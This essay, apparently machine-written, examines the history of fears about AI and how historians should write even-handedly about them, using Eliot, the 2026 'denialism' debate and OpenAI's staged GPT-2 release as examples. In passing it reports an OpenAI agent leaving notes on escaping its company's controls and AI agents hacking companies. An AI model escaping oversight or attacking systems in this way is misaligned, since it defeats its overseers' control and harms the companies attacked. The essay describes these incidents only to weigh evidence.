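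In 1951 Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Wiener's warning followed in 1960 and I. J. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion in 1965. This looks like five witnesses, but they weren't independent, since Turing had read Butler and Good had worked with Turing during the war. Good's paper also opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, which is an odd sentence to find in a history of fear. (Late in life he reportedly thought "extinction" would have been a better word than "survival".)

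Eliot may not belong on the list. Small (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reads the chapter as a parody in which neither man reasons well. Theophrastus jumps from processes that nobody could know about to confident statements of what must follow, and even says of his own premises that "nobody really holds them". Trost thinks machines will free people to study the "spiral vortices" that produce epic poems. Small does call the chapter strikingly prescient, but more about how people would argue over such machines than about the machines themselves.

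An argument can be good even if a novelist gives it to a fool. But if Theophrastus counts as an early pessimist, Trost must count as an early optimist. Trost's reply resembles Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener, that a machine's intentions come from its programmer. The belief that machines will stay under control is therefore also old, and people who quote only Theophrastus leave it out.

### What an early warning proves

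One reader commenting on *AI Doomerism in 1879* treated the long history of AI warnings as a reason to doubt them. The reader argued that if a Victorian could already foresee the main worries, modern warnings can't depend deeply on the technical details of today's AI. They might depend instead on a feeling that biological life is good and artificial life is cold and bad. This debunking explanation would apply to people who have studied AI for decades as well as to people who have never thought about it.

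Another reader replied that Leonardo da Vinci tried to design a flying machine without really understanding aerodynamics, but this doesn't show that the Wright brothers lacked technical reasons to expect their aeroplane to fly. The first reader's argument would also count against technical arguments that AI is safe. Some Victorians presumably said that tools always serve their masters, so anyone who makes such an argument now might just be repeating an old intuition.

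The first reader then made a narrower and better point. A Victorian could have worked out that disaster was possible, but many people now say it is more likely than not. If their reasons were already available in 1879, their disagreement with everyone else is probably not about the technical details of machine learning.

Some illustrative numbers show how much extra evidence such people need. Suppose the general argument, that it is dangerous to build something cleverer than ourselves, justifies a 5% chance of disaster. That is odds of 1 to 19. Someone who believes the chance is 60% has odds of 3 to 2, so the evidence since 1879 would have to be this many times more probable if disaster is coming than if it isn't:

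(3/2) ÷ (1/19) = 28.5

Eliot can't supply that evidence. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 60% has to say what the evidence is, whether it concerns how models acquire their goals or just how fast they are improving. Stopping at 5% takes much less evidence, and that chance would still be a good reason to worry.

George Eliot would have written her 1879 chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race" whether or not AI was going to be dangerous in 2026, so quoting it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. Victorians also published so much that anyone looking for passages that resemble the present will find some. The old texts do show that fear of intelligent machines existed long before AI companies.

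An early prediction is much better evidence if it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Wiener's warning about machines that follow the rules but win in ways nobody wants was fairly specific, and the attack on Hugging Face roughly fits it. That gives us some reason to take his reasoning seriously, and would even if he had published it in 2020. It doesn't confirm his further fear that such a machine could destroy a country.

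### "The deniers are us"

In June 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman published *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, named after Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. In the film, Gore rides a scissor lift to follow a line showing carbon dioxide levels up a screen. Bregman recalls how climate deniers kept changing their argument as the line rose. They said that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't causing it, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it was China's fault and too expensive to fix.

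Bregman thinks the liberal left, his own side, is now treating AI the same way, and concludes that "the deniers are us". Sceptics first called chatbots "stochastic parrots", a phrase that the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined in 2021 for systems that string words together without understanding them. Then, he says, sceptics claimed that AI could mimic but never reason, that no serious business used it, and that the industry was a bubble.

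Several of his facts need correcting. His rising line comes from METR, which measures AI by the length of the programming tasks it can do, in terms of how long they would take a skilled person. Bregman gives 30 seconds for 2022 and six hours for 2025, then says AI's capabilities double every three months. Six hours is 720 times 30 seconds, or about 9.5 doublings in 36 months, so his own figures give:

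36 / 9.5 ≈ 3.8 months per doubling

If task length had doubled every three months, AI would have been able to complete tasks of about 34 hours by 2025. Bregman also doesn't mention that METR's main measure is the length of task that AI completes about half the time. The trend is still very steep, so correcting these mistakes doesn't support the claim that progress had stopped.

Bregman also writes that Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public at all because it was so good at hacking. But according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic delayed the general release and gave selected companies the model first so they could prepare their defences. Bregman also objects to a widely shared finding that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, because the figure includes the 80% of companies that never ran one. If he is right, about three-quarters of the companies that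 tried AI still didn't succeed within six months.

His most serious mistake is to say that the central conviction of Bender, Gebru and the linguist Noam Chomsky was that AI would hit a wall any minute. Transformer's essay *The left is missing out on AI*, which criticises Bender at length, quotes her as writing that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". This is a claim about what meaning is, so no test score could refute it. Bender may be wrong, but if she has barely changed her view, as Transformer complains, she has not moved the goalposts.

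Other sceptics did predict that AI progress would stall. Transformer quotes the magazine *n+1*, which made this prediction in autumn 2025, a few weeks before three much better models came out. But Bregman's list combines claims by different people, and to show that somebody moved the goalposts, he would have to show the same person retreating from one claim to another. Even then, people should give up false claims. Doing so becomes suspicious when their conclusion never changes, however many of their reasons fail.

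Gore's graph is also stronger evidence for his warning than Bregman's is for his. Physicists can explain how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so more of it means more warming. Bregman's graph, which comes from METR, shows that AI is getting better at programming, but it doesn't show that people will lose control of it.

### The other charges of denial

Casey Newton made the comparison in a July 2026 column for Platformer, after the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters had reported that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's controls. When Newton posted about this on Bluesky, some people replied that the attack was marketing. Others said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, or that the agents were copying hacker stories in their training data.

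Newton likened the first reply to the climate deniers' claim that scientists are "in it for the money". The comparison is fair, given the evidence that the attack wasn't a stunt. Newton tells his readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so a cynic could suspect him of a financial motive too, but that wouldn't make the attack any less real. The reply about training data is different because it doesn't deny any established fact. Newton considers it more irrelevant than wrong, and adds that if science fiction can teach machines to misbehave, we should worry more.

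Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, identifies three grades of denial: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a stochastic parrot, and that it will have little effect on the economy. These claims are mostly about what AI can do, not whether it is dangerous. By his own account, only the first requires saying things that are plainly false. He accepts that chatbots predict the next word and that the promised disruption of office work had not yet arrived. He also says it is at best an open question whether new jobs will replace the old ones, as they did after earlier inventions, so people who disagree with him about that aren't deniers.

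Critics of alarm often cite Thomas Malthus, who warned just before farming and industry were transformed that population would outgrow the food supply. Mounk, unusually, uses Malthus to support alarm. In his account, Malthus was right about all of history up to his own time but wrong about what came next. Mounk thinks people who expect AI to affect jobs no more than the steam engine did will be wrong in the same way. The example fits either side, so it can't help us decide between them.

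Transformer has the best parallel with climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds like too little to matter, but its molecules absorb infrared radiation very well. "AI just predicts the next word" likewise makes a mechanism sound too weak to do anything important. The parallel is a good answer to people who infer from next-word prediction that AI can't do much, but it doesn't show that AI will do anything terrible.

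### Is refusing AI the same as denying it?

Some months before Bregman's essay and Newton's column, Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, objected to the label "denialism". She was answering the business professor Ethan Mollick and Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, who had written about "the rise of AI denialism". Bender says the label makes opponents of AI look frightened, ill-informed or guilty of wishful thinking, when they are knowingly fighting a project they reject. Her examples include trade unionists, people who campaign against data centres, and artists who object to companies taking their work. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* adds the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios using AI to undermine their jobs.

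Bender is right about these people. A screenwriter who strikes over AI obviously thinks it can do something. Her reply defends her own position less convincingly, because she also rejects the premise that "AI" is a thing. She can refuse the industry's vocabulary, but readers still need to know what the software can do, and they learn little from "it's a con" about a system that can break into another company.

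Mind Matters (2026) defines denialism as rejecting established facts despite strong evidence, and distinguishes it from ordinary denial, which is a way of coping with something unpleasant. The definition is a useful test, although Mind Matters may have its own reasons to want a narrow one, since it belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design.

| What someone says | What it is about | Does it contradict settled evidence? |
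|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack was a marketing stunt. | A past event | Yes |
| AI systems never improve. | Present abilities | Yes |
| Language models don't understand what they write. | What understanding is | No |
| AI progress will soon stall. | The future | No, though earlier versions of this forecast have failed |
| AI won't put many people out of work. | The future | No |
| AI won't cause a catastrophe. | The future | No |
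| We should refuse to build or use AI. | What people ought to do | No |

Only the first two resemble denying that the planet is warming. The forecast of a stall is a borderline case, because it was reasonable in 2023 and gets harder to defend each time somebody repeats it without a new reason.

Bregman is most wrong about policy. He describes "just say no" as the left's version of climate denial, and he rejects a moratorium because the data centres would move from California to Texas and then to Abu Dhabi. The point about data centres moving is a serious argument about whether a ban would work. But many people want a moratorium because they expect AI to kill everyone. They are more convinced of the danger than Bregman is, so the comparison to climate denial doesn't fit them.

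The label also doesn't fit people who change their minds. Transformer had criticised *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, for an article that compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. In September 2026, after more reports of agents hacking companies, the magazine published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The two articles may not show that any one person changed their mind, but they fit badly with the idea that the left is immune to evidence.

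### Both sides cite the climate

On September 14, 2026, the day Futrelle's article appeared, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax, "even wilder than" the "Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). Trump and Bregman both compared the AI debate with the climate debate, Bregman to discredit people who are calm about AI and Trump to discredit those who are afraid of it.

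Comparing people who dismiss AI risk to climate deniers seems to work by transferring the reader's opinion of one group to the other. It will probably persuade readers who despise climate deniers, but it may have the reverse effect on those who think the deniers were right. Attitudes to climate change and AI risk don't always go together. *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), a guest post on the climate-sceptic site Watts Up With That?, accuses governments of leaning "on climate towards alarm, on AI towards dismissal".

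The history of corporate deception is also hard to apply, because AI companies may not be doing what tobacco companies did, which was to pay people to say that the danger was unproven. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the cigarette makers' meeting at the Plaza Hotel in December 1953, but argues that AI companies use the opposite strategy, filling the debate with risks that might arise in the future instead of casting doubt on evidence of harm.

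That explanation doesn't fit well with what happened in September, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development or more government oversight, and share prices fell. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The companies might still expect new rules to hurt their rivals more than themselves. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, calls the risks overblown. Historians therefore can't predict which side an AI company will take just from knowing that it has a financial interest in the debate.

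### Have even-handed histories made alarm respectable?

An even-handed history could make AI warnings more persuasive, since some readers, like Reader B, take a historian's careful treatment of a warning as a point in its favour. A campaigner could encourage this mistake by telling people that Oxford scholars study the fear of machines. However, no documented case has turned up of anyone citing an even-handed scholarly history of AI fears as support for those fears.

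The two LessWrong posts come close, but they rely on Eliot's chapter itself, not on a historian's account of it. Small's article treats the frightened man and the calm one with equal care, which is the kind of history that critics of symmetry might worry about. Somebody could quote her phrase "strikingly prescient" to make Eliot sound like a prophet of AI doom. But anyone who read the article would learn that the chapter is a parody and that Theophrastus argues badly. Here, careful scholarship makes the old warning less useful to people who sound the alarm.

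Bregman is a historian, and his profession and fame may shield his weaker claims from scrutiny. One reader thanked him under the essay for writing "the piece I've been waiting for someone with reach to write" and called the climate parallel spot on. Another was unconvinced, replying that a language model does not think. The essay isn't an even-handed history, because Bregman explains why sceptics won't face the evidence but never asks what, besides the evidence, might explain his own fear.

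Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) is a history of how people came to realise that humanity could die out. Moynihan presents that realisation as an intellectual achievement, so anyone who cites the book to support a warning is citing an author who already takes extinction seriously.

People who warn about AI may have little use for even-handed historians, since they can quote Hinton or the heads of AI companies. People whose fears have little expert support would have more to gain. Someone could test whether they do gain by tracing who has cited a few scholarly histories of AI fears and counting how many treat the history as evidence that the fear is justified. Until someone does this, the charge that such histories legitimise alarm is plausible but unproven.

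## How can a historian be even-handed without misleading readers?

A historian can explain both sides by the same types of cause, then say separately how well the evidence supports each belief as of a stated date. Scholars have proposed several alternatives, some of which would give up the symmetry principle. Most of these proposals sound reasonable in the abstract, so it helps to try them on a real episode, such as OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its language model GPT-2.

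### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 14, 2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for not releasing the trained model. It released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

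OpenAI worried that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk, not that the models would cause human extinction. Packt Hub listed misleading news articles and phishing messages among the possible misuses.

Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai described the reaction a day later in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). Academic critics, he wrote, were calling the model nothing special and saying OpenAI had withheld it to get media attention. Howard made a case for releasing the model but didn't claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that GPT-2 had deserved "all the fanfare". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision, partly on the ground that fake media had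 never been so easy to make.

The version OpenAI released in February was 8% of the size of the full model. In May the company changed its position and announced a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. The next was about a quarter of full size, and the one in August was about half. OpenAI said then that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that it might change its mind if people used the half-sized version maliciously.

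By then, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, outside researchers had found that the model's text could be as credible as *New York Times* articles and was very difficult to detect. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as such programs became more reliable.

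OpenAI reported this finding when it was only just releasing the full model, so its evidence came mostly from the smaller versions. People who cite the finding as proof of a false alarm overlook this. It could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that people misused the model without OpenAI noticing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that staging the release gave it time to analyse risks and benefits, but that doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm.

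### Four ways to tell it

A historian could tell very different stories with these facts. The motives in the sketches below are guesses that she would have to check against emails and interviews. The first sketch debunks the fear.

> In February 2019 OpenAI announced a program that it said wrote too well to release to the public. The secrecy attracted far more attention than the program would have on its own, and by the summer Microsoft had agreed to invest a billion dollars in the company. Researchers who knew the field saw nothing special in the program. In November OpenAI quietly released the whole program and admitted it had no strong evidence of misuse.

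Readers of this sketch will conclude that the fear was a publicity stunt, and probably that later warnings from AI companies are too. Most of its details are accurate, though "quietly" is unfair because OpenAI published a report. But the sketch mentions the investment straight after the announcement without any evidence that one led to the other. It also leaves out the finding that GPT-2's text was credible, and any discussion of what the critics had to gain.

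The same events can vindicate the fear.

> OpenAI's researchers saw before almost anyone else that machines would soon write convincing lies. They held back their model, GPT-2, and academics who resented the attention sneered at them. Outside researchers found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as articles in the *New York Times*. By releasing the model in stages, OpenAI gave the world nine months to prepare for today's machine-written scams.

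This time readers will conclude that people who sound the alarm see dangers early. The sketch attributes insight to OpenAI and resentment to its critics, which is the habit Bloor wanted to break. It leaves out the lack of evidence of misuse and the five groups that had copied the model. It also treats scams written with much better models as confirmation of a fear about GPT-2.

A symmetric historian who stayed silent about the evidence might write this instead.

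OpenAI's staff and their critics could read the same samples. A year earlier, OpenAI had adopted a charter saying it expected to publish less because of safety concerns, and its reputation depended on looking careful. Many of its critics came from universities, where researchers share their code so that others can check it and careers depend on publishing. Holding back a model looked responsible to OpenAI's staff but like showing off to many of these critics.

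The sketch treats both groups alike, but readers don't learn from it whether there was anything to fear. Reader A, who took a historian's silence as a hint, may decide that there wasn't. Reader B may be impressed that a historian took the fear so seriously. The sketch also leaves out what researchers found in August. Those findings can't explain what anyone believed in February, so a historian who only explains beliefs has no obvious place for them.

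The last version keeps that paragraph and adds a statement of the evidence.

> The worry that GPT-2's text could pass for journalism was reasonable in February 2019, and research that year supported it. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse before it released the full model, but admitted that it could have missed some. People have since used much better models for fraud, but that doesn't show GPT-2 would have been useful for it. As of December 2026, nobody has shown that delaying the release prevented any harm. We can't tell from any of this whether more powerful AI will cause a catastrophe.

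Readers can now conclude that one part of the fear was well founded and that another remains unproven. The historian should also say that much of the evidence about misuse comes from OpenAI itself, because the company had an interest in how the episode looked. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review about wanting to create historical examples, so part of OpenAI's aim was to set a precedent.

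### Silence or a verdict?

Harry Collins thinks historians should keep their opinions of the evidence to themselves. In his 1991 defence of neutrality, he notes that a neutral scholar accused of using a biased method can answer by pointing to what she did. He and Trevor Pinch had done this when critics said they had adopted the parapsychologists' outlook. She can't answer criticism of how other people use her work in the same way. A historian who gives verdicts also has to be competent to give them, and few historians can judge a language model.

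Silence can improve the research too. In 1981 Collins advised sociologists to assume that the natural world does not constrain what people believe. A researcher who assumes this can't stop once she has found good evidence for a belief, so she may notice causes she would otherwise have missed.

Holman (2020), in *STS, Post-truth, and the Rediscovery of Bullshit*, accepts symmetry as a useful working method but thinks scholars should give a verdict when they have finished. "An impartial judge does not forever withhold a verdict," he writes. He would replace symmetry with "equity", which means looking for social and other causes behind every belief and then giving each belief the credibility it is due. In a footnote he concedes that his proposal keeps symmetry if symmetry only requires explaining true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Bloor stated the rule that way, so Holman's real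 objection is to withholding a verdict.

Holman shows how this works with flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected it twice, then approved it in 2015 with little new evidence. The FDA had changed its view of how patients weighed the benefits against the risks, largely because of a public meeting with them. Holman analysed the transcript of the meeting, then asked a colleague who knew nothing about the case to repeat the analysis without seeing who had funded which speakers. Both found that some women described their problem as a biological fault, while others traced it mainly to their relationships. The women who described a biological fault were the ones whose travel the manufacturer had paid for, and about two-thirds of the women who spoke had ties to the company.

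Holman shows that the decision could have gone the other way, then argues that it should have. An even-handed scholar might have stopped at the first claim. For the second, he relies on the philosopher Helen Longino, who thinks a community's conclusions deserve to count as knowledge only if the community meets conditions such as taking criticism seriously and not letting power decide who is heard. He has a good case that the FDA learned about patients' wishes from a skewed sample. But a skewed meeting doesn't prove that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits, so his judgment of the procedure is better supported than any verdict on the drug.

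A historian of AI could make the same distinction. She might be able to say that a company let only friendly researchers test its model, even if she couldn't say whether the model was safe.

A written verdict becomes outdated, so it needs a date. Someone assessing the fear about GPT-2 in August 2019 would have had less evidence than someone writing that November. The verdict also belongs in the same passage as the explanation, because people who quote the passage are more likely to include the verdict there than if it were in a preface.

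### Giving evidence its own place

The philosopher Karyn Freedman would drop the symmetry rule. In *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can’t explain* (2005), she accepts that standards of good reasoning come from society. But she thinks beliefs that people form after reflecting on those standards have a different kind of cause from beliefs formed without that reflection.

In Freedman's example, she gets out of bed, sees a bird on the windowsill and believes without reflection that it is there. The next day she recalls that she was wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp, so she concludes that she formed the belief reliably. She still believes there was a bird, but her standards of evidence are now among the causes of that belief. Freedman asks whether a commitment to such standards can be the same type of cause as a grudge or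 a mind-altering drug. If a historian says it can, because all three are social, then "same type" means almost nothing.

Her other main example shows that this doesn't favour true beliefs. A Jehovah's Witness who had been raped blamed herself, although a support group had told her she was in no way responsible. She had weighed both views, and by her religious community's standards only self-blame was rational. A historian who left out those standards could not explain why she blamed herself.

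Freedman's sorting would improve a history of GPT-2. One critic may have read the samples, compared them with earlier programs and concluded that the model was nothing special. Another may have repeated a colleague's joke. They held the same opinion, but the first critic's depended much more on evidence. However, Freedman doesn't supply the finer list of causes that she calls for, and historians would disagree about how to apply one. For example, OpenAI's charter could count as a standard for weighing risks or as a company habit.

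A historian may not have to give up symmetry to use this idea, because Freedman sorts beliefs by how people reached them, not by whether they were true. She could look for careful reasoning both among the people who were right and among those who were wrong, and report that she found more of it on one side. Freedman's approach does conflict with the strong programme's further demand that the same types of cause explain rational and irrational beliefs. Freedman has the better argument here, since it would be odd to explain a carefully considered belief and a thoughtless one in the same way.

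Latour's proposal, "matters of concern", is more limited. The historian would describe the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous together with the researchers, tests and detection software that supported it. Readers could then see how much the claim depended on each, but she would still have to say whether the support was strong enough.

Collins and Robert Evans would ask who had the relevant expertise. This works well here because "nothing special" is a judgement about GPT-2's technical originality, which machine-learning researchers could make, while whether criminals would find it useful is a question for people who study fraud and propaganda. An unoriginal program can still be dangerous, so the critics could have been right about originality without having answered the question about criminal use. Howard also thought the assessment needed people from several fields and a deep understanding of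 history in related fields. The approach helps less with catastrophe, because people disagree about who the experts are.

### Taking a side openly

A historian could also say which side she is on. Martin observed in 1998 that most scholars of science he met were highly committed to causes, methods or their own careers, but few liked to admit it in print. He suspected they distrusted open commitment because research gets some of its status from looking neutral. He and his co-authors had earlier told Collins that nobody should assume looking neutral helps. They argued that on subjects like poverty and war, committed scholars and activists often have more influence.

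When a historian is open about her position, readers can allow for it. But she can lose access to the other side's files, and readers who disagree may stop reading. Openness also suits some subjects better than others. Martin presumed that most scholars who studied torture technology would oppose it, and they could do so without prejudging any disputed fact. A historian who committed herself in advance to the view that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe would be prejudging the main question in dispute.

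Scholars of agnotology, the study of how people manufacture ignorance, deliberately take sides. Robert Proctor distinguishes ignorance that exists because nobody has learned the facts yet, ignorance that results from researchers choosing to study other things, and ignorance that somebody creates on purpose. Fernández Pinto, in *To Know or Better Not to*, identifies five methods that tobacco companies used to create this last kind: stressing uncertainty, paying for favorable research, recruiting eminent scientists, spreading their message through many outlets, and attacking unwelcome findings.

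Scientists do versions of all these things in good faith. Much of the research tobacco companies paid for was sound, but it dealt with heredity, infection and nervous tension instead of cigarettes. That makes it hard to say what the companies did wrong without saying that smoking causes cancer.

Agnotology and symmetry conflict here, because calling something ignorance implies that there was knowledge to be had, while Bloor and his colleague Barry Barnes questioned whether "knowledge" is more than what a community accepts. A critic could therefore say that the tobacco companies had merely changed how people produce knowledge. In *Tensions in agnotology* (2015), Fernández Pinto argued that her colleagues' unstated values were in tension with their descriptions. In her dissertation, *Learning from Ignorance* (2014), she recommended stating such values openly and examining them critically.

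She also answers the critic. In her view, these practices produce ignorance because a commercial purpose has replaced the search for knowledge, even though they still look like that search. She admits that the distinction between knowledge and ignorance needs more philosophical work, but her answer is promising because purposes are causes, and a symmetric historian can look for them on both sides. The historian can ask both sides the same questions and find that only one was trying to confuse people. This is a reply to Nowak's claim, in *From Symmetry to Ontological Hegemony*, that deliberate doubt-making makes it untenable to treat all claims symmetrically.

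In *Agnotological Challenges*, the philosopher Martin Carrier (2017) offers a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's motives. He compares what a study's design could show with the conclusions people draw from it. Fernández Pinto describes a good example, a trial in which patients taking the painkiller Vioxx had four times the risk of a heart attack of patients taking Aleve, another painkiller. Vioxx's manufacturer concluded that Aleve protected the heart. The trial could not establish that because it only compared the two drugs with each other, and nobody had shown that Aleve had such an effect.

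Carrier is concerned with "unjustified agreement" as well as false controversy, so his test applies to alarm as much as to dismissal. The studies of GPT-2's credibility can't prove that the model was dangerous, because they measured whether its text was convincing and not whether criminals would use it. OpenAI's search for misuse mostly covered the smaller versions, which leaves open whether the full model was harmless.

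Holman wants scholars to study indifference to truth, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit". It differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Holman, whose main example is Donald Trump, thinks any acceptable theory of knowledge must let us exclude habitual bullshitters as sources.

This makes him careful about accusing people of lying. He read all of Luntz's memo on global warming, and he points out that Luntz presented Republicans as having the better arguments and blamed Democrats for appealing to emotion. Luntz is therefore a less clear example of deliberate deception than the famous quotations suggest, although his advice to stress uncertainty still counts against him.

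Indifference to truth is also hard to prove from a single episode, and it doesn't show that a claim is false. As Frankfurt noted, a bullshitter may happen to be right. A historian who followed Holman and ignored Trump's statement that AI risk is a hoax would lose a bad reason to think AI safe but gain no reason to think it dangerous. The idea of indifference to truth is more useful against the charge that GPT-2 was only a stunt. OpenAI said what would change its plans, let outsiders study the model and reported that it had found no misuse. People who didn't care whether their warning was true would have had little reason to publish evidence against it.

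### Does she owe readers protection?

Defenders of symmetry can argue that a historian owes readers an honest, accurate explanation of why people believed what they did, and that if readers draw a bad inference from it, the mistake is theirs. She also can't easily correct for readers who err in opposite directions, since a sentence that stops one reader from dismissing a warning might encourage another to believe it. A historian who worried too much about misreadings might leave out facts, such as who funded a warning she thought was sound, and readers who found out would have good reason to distrust the rest of her book.

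The opposite answer is that people can mislead with true statements. Suppose a doctor tells a patient only that the company that makes his pills paid for the trials. This is true, but she knows that the pills work and can see that he is about to stop taking them. The accuracy of her statement would be a poor excuse. A historian is in a similar position if she describes who funded a warning, can guess what many readers will make of it, and knows that the evidence for the warning is good.

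Collins partly accepts this. He notes that some scientists left nuclear weapons research because they feared its consequences, and says that a scholar who expects her work to have bad effects may well give it up. If foreseeable harm can justify abandoning a study, it can surely justify a smaller change, such as adding a paragraph.

The second answer is more convincing if the duty is modest. It covers misreadings that the historian can foresee and make less likely by adding something true. She may not remove relevant facts, and she isn't responsible for a columnist who quotes only half of her sentence. She owes the same care to readers who might be falsely reassured as to those who might be falsely alarmed. If she can't judge the evidence, she can report what experts thought and when, or say that she doesn't know. In the GPT-2 example, meeting the duty takes six sentences, plus one to say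 that much of the evidence came from OpenAI.
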